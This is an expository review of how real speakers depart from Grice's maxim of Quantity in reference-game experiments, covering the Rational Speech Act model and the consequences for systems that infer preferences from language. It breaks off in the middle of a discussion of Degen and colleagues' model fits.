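# How far human speakers depart from Gricean informativeness, and what this means for inferring preferences from language

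## Grice's maxim and the ideal speaker in models of preference inference

Gricean informativeness is the idea that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as a conversation calls for, and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published it in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Linguists and psychologists took it up as a claim about how people talk, which experiments could test. Software that infers what a person wants from what the person says (preference inference) also needs an account of how people express their wants, and researchers usually start from one close to Grice's. Where people talk differently, the software can infer the wrong preferences, so it matters how far real speakers depart from the ideal and which departures cause the worst errors.

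### Grice's two rules of quantity

Grice observed that people who talk together usually share some purpose, even if it is a loose one. From this he drew his Cooperative Principle, that speakers should contribute what the purpose requires at that point in the conversation. Under it he grouped narrower rules, which he called maxims, into four categories. The maxims of Quality concern truth and evidence, the maxim of Relation is to be relevant, and the maxims of Manner concern clarity, brevity and order. The maxims of Quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" for the current purposes of the exchange, and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compared this to mending a car, where a person who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

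Grice was less sure of the second part of the maxim, the rule against saying too much, than of the first, and called it disputable. He allowed that someone who says too much might be wasting time without failing to cooperate. But he also suggested that surplus detail can raise side issues, and that hearers may go wrong by assuming it has some particular point. Another reason he gave for dropping the rule was that a speaker who keeps to what is relevant will leave out the surplus anyway. Davies and Katsos, in *Reference and Informativeness as cognitive processes in verbal communication*, read this as a concession that saying too much is a milder fault than breaking the other maxims. Grice's remark about hearers matters most for preference inference, because a listener who looks for the point of an idle detail may decide that the speaker cares about it.

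Grice also had to explain why we should expect people to follow the maxims. His first answer, the one experiments can check, was that people do follow them, having learned the habit as children. He considered this a well-recognised empirical fact, but he wanted a stronger argument that following the maxims is reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation. He admitted he was unsure whether he could provide one.

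Grice also conceded that he had stated the maxims too narrowly, as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, when they also talk to influence and direct what others do. Telling somebody what you want is one way of doing that. How much detail it requires depends on what the listener will go on to do, which the speaker may not know. Grice compared information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it. He thought there was a presumption in favor of including a detail if it would help the hearer answer a good range of likely questions.

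### The basic terms in one everyday request

Suppose Ben is in a shop, looking at a shelf with two brands of cow's milk and one oat milk in a green carton. His flatmate Ana wants the oat milk, because a friend who cannot drink cow's milk is coming to stay. She has to tell Ben by text message.

Ana and Ben both know that the fridge is empty, and each takes the other to know it. That fact is part of their common ground, which Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. If they had looked in the fridge separately, and neither knew that the other had looked, they would hold the same belief, but on Clark's account it would not be common ground. Only Ana knows about the visitor and only Ben can see the shelf, so each has privileged information, meaning information that only one of the two parties has.

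Audience design means fitting an utterance to what a particular listener knows and needs. Ana does this if she remembers that Ben has not heard about the visitor and writes "oat milk". If she writes "the oat milk in the green carton", she overspecifies, because the shelf holds only one oat milk and Ben does not need the colour. Ana cannot see the shelf, though, and may have had good reason to add it. If she writes "milk", she underspecifies, because Ben needs to know which kind to bring home. An egocentric speaker, whose wording follows her own knowledge where it differs from the listener's, could write "milk" without noticing that anything is missing. Ana has been thinking about the visitor all day, so to her the word already means oat milk.

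Underspecification overlaps with ambiguity but is distinct from it. Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, calls an expression ambiguous when it has more than one distinct meaning, as "bank" does, and vague when it has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. Ana's "milk" need not be either, because a clear word can still cover more than she wants. Grice accordingly put "Avoid ambiguity" under Manner, not Quantity. Both ambiguity and underspecification leave the listener with several candidates for what the speaker meant, so experiments on ambiguous wording also bear on whether speakers give enough information.

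### How a reference game works

Messages like Ana's are hard to study because an observer can rarely say exactly how much detail would have been enough. A reference game removes that difficulty. The experimenter shows a display of several objects, tells only the speaker which one is the target, and asks for a description that will let a listener pick it out. The objects share some features, so some descriptions fit one object and others fit several. In an example from Davies and Katsos, the target is a large red triangle, and the display also holds a small blue triangle and a large red square. Either "the large triangle" or "the red triangle" would identify the target, so "the large red triangle" has one more adjective than the listener needs.

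Experimenters score a description by comparing it with the shortest one that singles out the target. A description with extra attributes counts as overspecified, and one that fits more than one object counts as underspecified. Counting rules vary, and so do the reported rates. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) follows an earlier study of furniture displays in treating any mention of colour as redundant, because colour was never necessary there. In one of the experiments, the speaker did have to mention size, but the count still included "brown chair", which mentions an unnecessary colour and fails to identify the target. A rate of redundant colour words can therefore include underspecified descriptions as well as overspecified ones.

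Some researchers collect bets instead of descriptions. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) describe an online version in which participants divided 100 dollars among the possible answers. Separate rounds of betting covered which word a speaker would use, which object a listener would take the speaker to mean, and which object was the likely target before anyone had spoken. The bets give graded probabilities that researchers can compare with a model's, and in that experiment the two correlated strongly. But betting on which word a speaker would choose from a short list is quite different from speaking, and Goodman and Frank describe the early production tasks as extremely restricted.

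### The Rational Speech Act model

The model behind those comparisons is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which turns Grice's picture into probabilities. It involves three agents. The first is a literal listener, who knows what words mean and nothing about why people choose them. On hearing an utterance *u*, this listener spreads belief over the objects *o* that *u* is true of:

$$P_{L_0}(o \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u,o)\,P(o)$$

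Here $\mathcal{L}(u,o)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 if it is false, $P(o)$ is the probability of the object before anyone speaks, and the sign ∝ means that the values keep these proportions while adding up to 1. The second agent is a speaker, who chooses words by their effect on the literal listener:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o) \propto \exp\{\alpha\,[\ln P_{L_0}(o \mid u) - c(u)]\}$$

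The logarithm measures informativeness. It is zero when the utterance would make the literal listener certain of the right object, and it falls as that chance shrinks. The term $c(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length. The number α sets how strictly the speaker maximises: at 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker settles on the best utterance nearly every time. The third agent, the pragmatic listener, works backwards from the words by Bayes' rule:

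$$P_{L_1}(o \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid o)\,P(o)$$

In the review *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) matches the informativeness term to Grice's maxim of Quantity and the cost term to part of his maxim of Manner. The match is looser for the second part of Quantity, which is to give no more information than required. An extra true word can never lower the literal listener's chance of finding the right object, so only the cost term discourages it.

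For example, a display from Degen and colleagues holds a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, all equally likely to be the target. The speaker may use a size word, a colour word, or both. The table gives the literal listener's beliefs after each phrase. Its last column gives how often a speaker who means the small blue pin uses that phrase when α is 1 and there is no penalty per word.

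| Phrase | Big blue pin | Big red pin | Small blue pin | Speaker's use for the small blue pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| small | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| big blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| big red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| small blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The phrases "small", "blue" and "small blue" are all true of the small blue pin. They give the literal listener a chance of 1, 0.5 and 1 of finding it, and dividing each by their sum of 2.5 produces the last column. "Small" already makes the listener certain, so adding "blue" gives no more information. As α increases, the probability of "blue" alone falls toward zero, and the probabilities of "small" and "small blue" each approach one half.

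Any penalty for length breaks the tie in favour of the short phrase. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) uses a version of the model that divides the listener's probability by the length of the utterance, then raises the result to the power α. If length is counted in words, "small" is twice as likely as "small blue" for the pins when α is 1, and eight times as likely when α is 3. The longer phrase could be more likely only if it took less effort to say, which Degen and colleagues call highly dubious. Yet people routinely say "the small blue pin" when they see displays like this one. The basic model doesn't explain why, and one fix is to let words apply to objects by degrees.

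The pragmatic listener's contribution is easiest to see with single words. Suppose the speaker may use only "big", "small", "blue" or "red", and uses "blue". The word is equally true of both blue pins, but a speaker who meant the small one would have used "small" two times in three. A speaker who meant the big one could only choose between "big" and "blue", each of which leaves two candidates. Because the speaker did not use "small", the pragmatic listener puts 60 per cent on the big blue pin. With α at 4, the figure rises to 89 per cent.

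### From pins to preferences

Preference inference keeps this machinery and changes what the words are about. Where the object stood, researchers put a reward function, a numerical description of what a person wants that gives each outcome or action a value. The listener no longer asks which pin the speaker means, but what the speaker would have to want in order to talk like this:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{utterance}) \propto P(\text{utterance} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})$$

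The last term is the prior, which is what the listener believed about the speaker's wants before hearing the utterance. The term before it is the speaker model, which is the assumed probability of each utterance given what the speaker wants.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses mushroom picking as its example. Each mushroom has features, such as being blue or having spots, and a list of weights *w* gives every feature a value. The reward for picking a mushroom is the sum of the weights of its features. If spots are worth +1 and blue is worth −2, a spotted blue mushroom is worth −1. A guide who knows the weights tells a listener either which mushroom to take or what one feature is worth. A literal listener who hears that blue is worth −2 rules out every list of weights that gives blue a different value, and learns nothing about spots. A pragmatic listener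 asks which weights would have made that remark a good choice, and so draws conclusions about features the guide never mentioned.

The guide in this model also has a different aim from the speaker with the pins. Sumers and colleagues replace accuracy of belief with the reward that the listener will go on to earn. Grice asked for this kind of generalisation when he conceded that people talk to direct the actions of others. The new aim takes relevance into account, because a true remark about a feature that will never affect a choice earns the listener nothing and the ideal guide has no reason to make it.

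Goodman and Frank present the rational speaker as an assumption that listeners make, "perhaps optimistic", and treat the rationality of actual speakers as a separate question. They acknowledge a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and prone to error. This separation does no harm in a theory of human listeners, because if people idealise one another, a model of how they listen should do the same. But a system meant to infer what somebody wants succeeds only if P(utterance | reward) resembles the way people with those wants actually talk. Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. This mismatch between the assumed speaker and the real one is usually called misspecification.

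### What the speaker model takes for granted

Four assumptions about the speaker do most of the work, and experiments can test each of them.

- The speaker knows what the listener knows. The speaker chooses words by predicting the literal listener's reaction, so the prediction has to be right. The basic equations guarantee this by using one display, one prior and one set of word meanings for both parties. Grice had made a similar condition for working out what a speaker implies: both parties must have the relevant facts, and both must know or assume that they do. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of alerts in a time-critical task, notes that a speaker's adaptation depends on the speaker's estimate of the listener's knowledge. Ana's estimate is wrong if she forgets that Ben has not heard about the visitor.
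- The speaker weighs the available alternatives. Behind the sign ∝ in the speaker equation is a comparison with every other utterance on a list that the modeller wrote. Goodman and Frank use three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. If "my friend has a hat" is the only other thing to say, then "my friend has glasses" points to the face without a hat, with a probability of 75 per cent when α is 1. Add "glasses but no hat" to the list at no extra cost, and the probability drops to 50 per cent.
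- The speaker mentions what matters. A detail matters when the listener would do worse without it, and a speaker who maximises the listener's reward will seldom leave such a detail out.
- The speaker mentions little else. The cost of words discourages surplus, as the second part of Quantity does. A listener who relies on this takes each detail as a sign that the detail counts. Told about a green carton, Ben may walk past the same oat milk when another shop sells it in a white one.

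These assumptions can fail separately. Ana may intend to mention whatever matters and still write "milk" because she has misjudged what Ben knows. To Ben, this looks the same as if she had no preference.

### Why silence counts as evidence

If speakers nearly always mention what they want, a listener can infer that they probably do not want what they leave out. For example, Ben thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana wants oat milk, and otherwise that any milk will do. He assumes that she would write just "milk" 5 per cent of the time if she wanted oat milk, and 95 per cent of the time if any milk would do. When she writes "milk", his estimate of the chance that she wants oat milk falls to about 2 per cent.

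If people who want oat milk instead leave the word out 40 per cent of the time, because they take it to be obvious, Ben should put the chance that the speaker wants it at about 15 per cent after the same message, seven times the earlier figure. If they left it out as often as people who do not mind, he would learn nothing from the message and should stay at 30 per cent. What he can learn from the missing word depends on the ratio of the two omission rates, both of which come from his speaker model.

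The textbook case in linguistics has the same structure. On hearing that Alex ate some of the cookies, most people conclude that Alex did not eat all of them. Degen models this with four cookies, where every number eaten from none to four is equally likely. Taken literally, "some" leaves a 25 per cent chance that Alex ate all four. When α is 1, a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" 80 per cent of the time, so a pragmatic listener who hears "some" puts that chance at about 6 per cent. The classical version of the reasoning requires that the stronger sentence would have been relevant, that the speaker would have used it if it were true, and that the speaker knew whether it was true.

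Two of Grice's examples, in which a speaker says less than the listener needs, show how much the listener's conclusion depends on beliefs about the speaker. In one, a tutor recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only his English and his attendance. The tutor knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. In the other, somebody planning a trip asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker does not know the town.

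Preference inference relies on omissions more than either example does. A reward function assigns a value to every feature, but a short message names only one or two, so a pragmatic listener has to infer the other values largely from what the speaker left out. The speaker may have left something out because they believed the message was already clear, an explanation the basic speaker equation does not include. *Must AI Spell It Out?* notes a similar gap in earlier tests of speaker models that plan around a listener whose knowledge changes. Those tests used simulated listeners, which did not account for the possibility that the speaker had simply overlooked something.

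## Experiments on redundant description

When Ana mentions a green carton, whether Ben should take that as a sign of what she wants depends on how often people add such details for other reasons. Psychologists have counted redundant words in reference games for decades, and the counts vary greatly between tasks.

### How often people say too much

In an experiment by Deutsch and Pechmann (1982), adults looked at objects of different sizes and colours and named one they would like to give as a present. *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) reports that the speakers rarely left it unclear which object they meant. Almost nobody said "the apple" when there was a red one and a green one. But on more than a quarter of trials, speakers included a word the listener didn't need.

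Engelhardt and colleagues ran a production experiment with ten students. Each student told a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, how to rearrange objects on the other side of a divider. A typical display held an apple on a towel, a frog, an empty towel and an empty box. The students worked from greyscale pictures, so they could not identify objects by colour. When there was only one apple, "the apple" was enough, yet in 30 per cent of instructions the students said something like "the apple on the towel". When there were two apples, they included a phrase of that kind 98 per cent of the time, so they hardly ever said too little. The redundant phrase was twice as common when the apple had to go to the other towel as when it had to go into the box (40 against 20 per cent), but with so few speakers the difference could be due to chance.

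Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, suspected that the layout had encouraged the extra words, because the apple on its towel was the only object made of two things and the second towel drew more attention to the first. They showed 24 speakers a row of four separate objects and had them ask a pictured listener to pass one. Only 81 of 960 requests, or 8.4 per cent, were redundant. When the display held two objects of the same kind, speakers failed to specify which one they meant in about 3 per cent of requests.

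Their choice of pictures helped to keep the rate of redundancy down. They first showed each picture on its own and excluded any that people described with an adjective more than 60 per cent of the time, such as a broken cup, which 88 per cent of descriptions called broken. Speakers also studied each display before learning which object to ask for, although an earlier experiment by Davies and Katsos without that pause produced a similar rate of 6 per cent. Experiments they review with busier displays found rates of 21 and 25 per cent. The rate of redundancy therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the speakers.

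### What moves the rate

People add colour unnecessarily more often than any other detail. It accounted for 54 per cent of the redundant descriptions that Davies and Katsos collected, compared with 20 per cent for size, 8 per cent for material and 5 per cent for position on the screen. One reason may be that an object's colour doesn't depend on the objects around it, whereas calling it "big" requires a comparison. Some speaker models represent this difference by making colour words apply more reliably than size words.

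The objects around the target also affect how often speakers overspecify. Carbary and Tanenhaus found that speakers overspecified 11 per cent of the time when nothing else in the display shared a feature with the target, and 25 per cent when something did, as when a striped shirt appeared with a striped cat. In *The effect of scene variation on the redundant use of color*, Koolen, Goudbeek and Krahmer (2013) found that speakers used more redundant colour words when the objects in a scene differed in more ways. Koolen, Krahmer and Swerts report a similar effect of clutter in realistic scenes in *How distractor objects trigger referential overspecification*.

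In some of this work, the same people described both varied and uniform displays, so a habit picked up on one could have carried over to the other. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, avoided this by giving each participant only one kind. Her 39 English speakers and 39 Spanish speakers looked at a paper doll and asked the experimenter for its clothes, one at a time, from displays of four different garments. Since no display held two dresses, "the dress" was always enough. The table shows how often people named the colour anyway. It also includes her results for geometrical figures, from separate experiments with the same procedure.

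| Objects | Colours in the display | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Four different colours | 95% | 59% |
| Clothes | All one colour | 37% | 5% |
| Geometrical figures | Different colours | 46% | 14% |
| Geometrical figures | All one colour | 0% | – |

Every factor in the table makes a large difference. People named colours more often when the colours varied, when they spoke English, and when they were asking for clothes, whose colour people tend to care about. English speakers still named the colour in over a third of requests for clothes even when every garment on the screen was the same colour.

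Individuals varied widely around these averages. Of the 39 English speakers, 23 named the colour every time, including six who saw only one-colour displays. Only two of the Spanish speakers did so. A rate of 37 per cent can come from a few people who always mention colour and many who almost never do. A listener who has heard several requests from the same person could learn whether that person names colours out of habit, and if so give the next colour word less weight.

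Speakers are also more likely to mention a colour when it is unusual. In a second experiment, Rubio-Fernández had 29 Spanish speakers ask for one of twelve different objects in a grid. They never mentioned the colour of things that looked as expected, such as a yellow lemon. The 14 participants who received only the standard instructions mentioned colour 6 per cent of the time for manufactured things that come in many colours, such as a bicycle, and 14 per cent of the time for oddly coloured things, such as a pink banana. She notes that in another experiment, which used different pictures, Dutch speakers named odd colours about 75 per cent of the time. Dutch speakers, like English speakers, put the adjective before the noun.

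### The case that redundancy helps the listener search

Rubio-Fernández argues that most of this pattern makes sense if the aim of a request is to help the listener find an object quickly. If a cup is the only blue thing on a crowded table, the word "blue" helps the listener spot it sooner, even though there is no other cup. The word doesn't help if everything on the table is blue. Word order matters for the same reason. An English listener hears "blue" before "cup" and can start looking at once, whereas a Spanish listener hears "taza azul" and may have found the cup before hearing the colour. On this view, the second part of Grice's maxim is still reasonable, but counting words against the shortest identifying description is the wrong way to apply it, because a longer description can be more efficient if it saves the listener enough time.

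The experiment with oddly coloured objects, such as a pink banana, also tested whether speakers were thinking of the listener. Fifteen participants received an extra warning that earlier volunteers had caused confusion by asking for "the box" when there were two boxes of different sizes. The story was false, and it did not mention colour. Those who heard it used colour words for oddly coloured objects 67 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the other participants. The rate stayed at zero for ordinary fruit and animals, and the rise for manufactured objects was not significant. The warned speakers therefore added colour mainly where the object's name alone would mislead a listener, who would start by looking for a yellow banana, for example. If they had simply become more cautious, they might have added colour everywhere. The sample was small, but the effect is hard to explain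 if speakers only describe what stands out to them.

Later experiments support the link between redundant description and search. *Search Efficiency Drives Reference Production Across Modalities, But Colour Is Special* (Giles, Rubio-Fernandez and Mollica, 2026) reviews studies in which redundant colour words became steadily more common as displays grew denser. The increase was as much as sevenfold when the target was the only object of its colour. But the experimenters had varied ease of search only through colour, so it was unclear whether speakers were helping listeners or just responding to something peculiar to colour.

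Giles and colleagues tested this using sound. In their fictional factory, baseball bats fell one at a time onto a hard surface. Participants could see each bat's colour and hear whether it was wooden or metal, then described one bat to a fictional co-worker. Each participant had first sorted a range of colours and impact sounds, so that the researchers could pick some that the person told apart easily and some that were borderline. In each display, one attribute was enough to identify the bat, making the other redundant.

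The 72 participants added the redundant attribute most often when it was clear and the attribute they needed was borderline. Based on the fitted coefficients, the odds of adding it were then about three times as high as in the reverse case. They were also about two and a half times as high as when both attributes were clear, so people were not simply listing whatever they could make out easily. The pattern held for sound as well as colour.

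The search account predicts this result, but the speakers' own uncertainty could also explain it. A borderline colour was borderline for the speaker too, and someone unsure whether a bat was yellow or orange might have added "wooden" for that reason. Ralph was fictional, so nobody could measure whether the extra word would have helped him. In the example that Giles and colleagues use to define redundancy, all three bats, one green and two blue, are metal, so the word "metal" could not narrow the search.

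More surprisingly, the odds of adding a redundant colour were about four times those of adding a redundant material, a larger effect than that of making the extra word useful. The researchers had matched the differences in colour and in material for how easily each person could detect them, so ease of discrimination could not explain the gap. However, participants saw the colours but heard the materials, which might have affected the result.

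A second experiment with 60 people removed that complication. Participants saw shapes that were either coloured in one of two similar shades of blue-green or striped in one of two directions. In the 34 trials analysed, the name of the shape was enough to identify the object. Another 14 trials also required an adjective, so that participants would not get used to naming only the shape. The researchers chose shades that differed less noticeably than the stripe directions. Participants built their descriptions by clicking on buttons, so colour words were no quicker to produce than "vertical striped". They still added colour far more often than direction, and it made little difference whether the buttons said "green" and "blue" or the rarer "jade" and "teal". They did not add more redundant words when there were more objects to search through, although the experiment was too small to rule out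 such an effect.

Giles and colleagues suggest that people may learn from experience that mentioning colour usually helps listeners identify an object, and then keep mentioning it when it does not. If so, the habit can be efficient over a lifetime even if it sometimes produces redundant descriptions.

### The case that redundancy is easier for the speaker

Engelhardt and colleagues propose that speakers give redundant descriptions because they think of the apple on the towel as a single striking thing. To say just "the apple", a speaker would have to notice that the listener does not need to hear about the towel and then delete it from the description, and speakers sometimes do not make that effort. A related argument starts from the finding that people often begin talking before they have looked at the whole display. A speaker can see at a glance that a cup is blue, but has to check the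 other objects to find out whether the listener needs to know its color. Saying "blue" regardless may be less work than checking.

Some of the best evidence for this side comes from naming difficulty. People mention colour less when the colours in a display are similar. In *Color in Reference Production*, Viethen, van Vessem and colleagues (2017) found that most of this drop came from similar colours being hard to name, rather than from their being less help in finding the object, as the search account would suggest. When the target's colour had a basic name, such as "blue", speakers mentioned colour less only if the other objects were very close in colour. Making the target's size stand out more had no effect on how often people mentioned colour.

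Rubio-Fernández has several replies. In a display of four objects, a speaker can see at a glance that there is only one cup, so there is little checking to avoid. Naming an extra property also takes more effort than leaving it out. A truly self-centred speaker would say "the cup" and, if there turned out to be two, let the listener ask which one. And adding a colour in case there is a second cup somewhere already helps the listener.

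She also argues that the question has no answer when people talk face to face, because whatever stands out to the speaker will usually stand out to the listener too. This seems right, but it weakens her own case as well as the opposing one, since a speaker who names the most striking feature for selfish reasons will often use the same words as a considerate one. Her warning experiment is the strongest evidence that consideration plays some part, while ease is best supported by the naming results. To separate the two properly, an experimenter has to give the speaker information that the listener lacks. Speakers in those conditions do sometimes inadvertently include what only they know in their descriptions.

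The dispute doesn't matter much for a system trying to work out what somebody wants. On either account, the speaker mentions the colour because it helps the listener find the object or because it is easy to say, and neither reason suggests that the speaker would mind a different colour.

### What extra words do to listeners

Researchers have tested whether listeners object to redundant words, whether such words slow comprehension, and whether listeners assume the speaker had a particular reason for including them, as Grice feared.

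Engelhardt and colleagues had 22 students rate recorded instructions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant adequate and 5 meant that the instruction could not be better. When the only apple moved from its towel to the box, "put the apple in the box" scored 4.91 and "put the apple on the towel in the box" scored 4.30, a significant difference in the direction Grice would expect. The comparison for moves from towel to towel was faulty because the short instruction, "put the apple on the towel", was confusing. The researchers changed it to "the other towel" and repeated the experiment. The short instructions scored 4.69 and 4.64 and the redundant ones 4.41 and 4.21, but the difference was not significant. They concluded that listeners do not mind redundancy.

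Davies and Katsos thought the scale had encouraged listeners to give generous marks to any instruction that was more than adequate. They repeated the experiment with 24 students, asked how natural each instruction sounded, and got 4.71 for the short instructions and 4.10 for the redundant ones, a significant difference. The two studies differ less in their ratings than in their conclusions. In both, listeners somewhat preferred the shorter instructions and gave much lower ratings to instructions that did not say which object to move.

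Davies and Katsos found a clearer penalty for redundancy with simpler displays and phrases such as "the big star". Listeners rated redundant requests 3.95 and short ones 4.87, and took 1,421 milliseconds to rate the redundant requests, compared with 929 for the short ones. But those times measure how long listeners took to judge the wording, and a listener could find the star immediately and still wonder why the speaker called it big.

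Eye movements show the listener's search more directly. Engelhardt and colleagues analysed data from 20 listeners. When they heard "put the apple on the towel in the box", the listeners glanced at the empty towel and looked at the box about 300 milliseconds late. They nearly always went on to move the apple correctly, and the raters' tolerance of redundant descriptions suggests that people do not notice the delay.

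Researchers disagree about what caused the glance. Engelhardt and colleagues think the explanation is entirely grammatical, because "put" requires a destination and "on the towel" briefly sounds like one. Davies and Katsos believe that listeners also apply Grice's rule and infer that, since a speaker shouldn't need to say which apple when there is only one, the towel must be the destination. A 1995 experiment by Tanenhaus and others supports their view. Listeners looked at the wrong towel on 55 per cent of trials when there was one apple, but on only 15 per cent when there were two. The other side replies that speakers often do add the redundant phrase, and almost never say "put the apple on the towel" about an apple that is already on one, so experience should have taught listeners the opposite expectation. Neither argument settles the matter, and we can learn little from the delay about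 redundant adjectives, because "blue" in "the blue cup" can't be read a second way.

For adjectives, the results depend on how much searching the listener has to do. Rubio-Fernández describes a 2011 brain-response study by Engelhardt and others, in which people saw two shapes and heard a phrase such as "the red square". When the other shape was a circle, which made "red" redundant, they were slower to press a button for the target's position. They also showed an early N400, a brain response associated with words that are unexpected or hard to fit into the meaning of a sentence. The researchers concluded that overspecification impairs comprehension. But with two shapes there is almost nothing to search, and people seldom use redundant adjectives for such displays. In Rubio-Fernández's own experiments with two figures, speakers added a redundant colour less than 25 per cent of the time and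 never a redundant size. With larger displays, both rates were above 60 per cent.

Her eye-tracking experiment gave the opposite result. Listeners found the target faster when they heard a redundant colour word, in every kind of display she used. Giles and colleagues cite several other studies, including eye-tracking work by Rehrig and colleagues, in which distinctive details helped people find what the speaker meant. They make an exception for displays in a single colour, where a colour word fits every object and is more likely to slow the listener down. The studies therefore disagree about harm mostly because they used different tasks. Redundant words help when the listener has a lot to look through and the word narrows the search, but are a nuisance when the listener has already found the object or has to judge the sentence.

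Listeners' conclusions matter more for preference inference than a delay of a few hundred milliseconds. Davies and Katsos summarise experiments by Sedivy and others in which the display held a big glass, a small glass and a big jug. On hearing "big", listeners looked at the big glass before they heard the noun. They seem to have reasoned that nobody would call the jug big when there was only one jug. Colour words did not prompt this inference for objects whose colour people routinely mention. In an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy, the inference disappeared when the speaker had been plainly unreliable in other instructions. So listeners infer more from some adjectives than from others and revise their idea of the speaker as they go, while a system with one fixed speaker model does neither.

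### From describing an object to wanting one

In most of these experiments, the experimenter chose the object to be described, such as a blue dress, and the participant had no reason to care about its color. The rates are therefore useful for estimating how often people mention a feature they don't care about.

Suppose a shop assistant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a customer cares about colour, and assumes that customers who care always mention it. The customer asks for "the blue dress". If indifferent customers name the colour 5 per cent of the time, the rate for Spanish speakers with one-colour displays, the assistant should now be 90 per cent sure that colour matters to this customer. At 37 per cent, the rate for English speakers with the same displays, the assistant should be 54 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, the rate for English speakers with varied colours, the assistant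 should be 31 per cent sure, barely more than before the request.

The assumption that customers who care always say so is a guess, and reference games cannot be used to measure how often they do. Participants in these games are told which object to ask for, so there is no way to compare speakers who care about its colour with speakers who don't. Deutsch and Pechmann came closer by letting people choose the present themselves, but they studied whether the words identified the object, not which of its features made it a good present.

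Identifying an object also takes less information than expressing a preference. "The blue cup" succeeds if the listener picks up the right cup. If that cup is missing, the listener has to know whether the speaker would prefer a red cup or a blue mug, and the phrase is equally consistent with either. Reference games don't test this because the target is always present.

Speakers in these experiments could also see every candidate, whereas a customer who asks a travel agent for a quiet hotel near the station has not seen the list of hotels. The customer has to decide whether to say "quiet" without knowing whether it rules out half of them or none.

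## Models that treat redundancy as rational

The basic Rational Speech Act (RSA) model does not explain why people often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. Degen and colleagues kept the model's assumption that speakers are cooperative but changed how it represents word meanings. In their version, adding "blue" can be worth the effort if "small" does not quite settle which pin the speaker means. Other researchers explain the same descriptions by preference or habit, and their models can fit the data about as well.

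### Words that fit by degrees

Degen and colleagues let a word's value for an object be any number from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1. In their simplest version, a size word has the value *x* for an object it is true of and 1 − *x* for an object it is false of. Colour words work the same way with their own *x*, and the value of a two-word phrase is the product of the values of its words. We can think of *x* as the word's reliability, because the mathematics is the same as if each word kept its ordinary meaning with probability *x* and otherwise took the opposite meaning.

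Take the display with a big blue pin, a big red pin and a small blue pin, and let size words have a reliability of 0.8 and colour words 0.99. When the literal listener hears "small", the two big pins get a value of 0.2 each and the small one gets 0.8:

$$P_{L_0}(\text{small blue pin} \mid \text{small}) = \frac{0.8}{0.2+0.2+0.8} \approx 0.67$$

For "small blue", the big blue pin gets 0.2 × 0.99, the big red pin 0.2 × 0.01 and the small blue pin 0.8 × 0.99:

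$$P_{L_0}(\text{small blue pin} \mid \text{small blue}) = \frac{0.792}{0.198+0.002+0.792} \approx 0.80$$

The word "blue" nearly rules out the red pin, which the listener might otherwise have picked after misjudging the sizes. Informativeness rises by the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which is 0.18 nats.

Adding a size word helps far less when the target is the big red pin. "Red" alone gives the listener a 0.980 chance of finding it, and "big red" raises this to 0.988, a gain of only 0.007 nats. If the penalty for an extra word is between 0.007 and 0.18, the speaker does better by adding colour to "small" but not by adding size to "red". With a penalty of 0.12 per word and α (how strictly the speaker maximises utility) at 23, the model's speaker adds redundant colour 80 per cent of the time and redundant size 7 per cent. Degen and colleagues cite observed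 rates of 79 and 7 per cent from van Gompel and others.

The paper's table shows 0.48 and 0.50 instead of 0.67 and 0.80 because the word values were exponentiated before being normalised, as noted in Linglib, a library of formalised linguistic models. As a result, adding "big" lowers the listener's chance of finding the big red pin from 0.57 to 0.52 in the table, so the speaker has a reason to leave the word out even without a penalty for extra words. With the equation as printed, only such a penalty gives the speaker a reason to omit it.

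The same arithmetic explains why people mention colour more in varied displays. If all three pins are blue, "blue" multiplies every value by 0.99, so the gain is zero. With three big red pins instead of one, the gain rises to 0.46 nats.

*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) applies similar reasoning to messages in general. Each added descriptor gives the listener one more independent observation of what the speaker means, but carries a fixed penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, because poor light that makes the listener misjudge "small" may also make "blue" hard to judge.

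### Three experiments

Degen and colleagues tested their model with pairs of people playing reference games online. The speaker could type anything into a chat box, and the listener clicked on an object. In the first experiment, 58 pairs saw displays of three to five objects of the same type, in which either size or colour was enough to identify the target. Speakers mentioned colour redundantly much more often than size. By the fitted coefficients, the odds of a redundant colour word were about 18 times as high when half the other objects differed from the target in colour as when none did. Redundant size words also became more common when sizes varied more, but they remained rare.

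The researchers then estimated which parameter values best explained the descriptions. The estimates were 0.79 for the reliability of size, 0.88 for the reliability of colour, 31.4 for α, and close to zero for the cost of both kinds of word. The model's predictions correlated with the observed proportions at 0.99 across types of display and at 0.85 across individual items.

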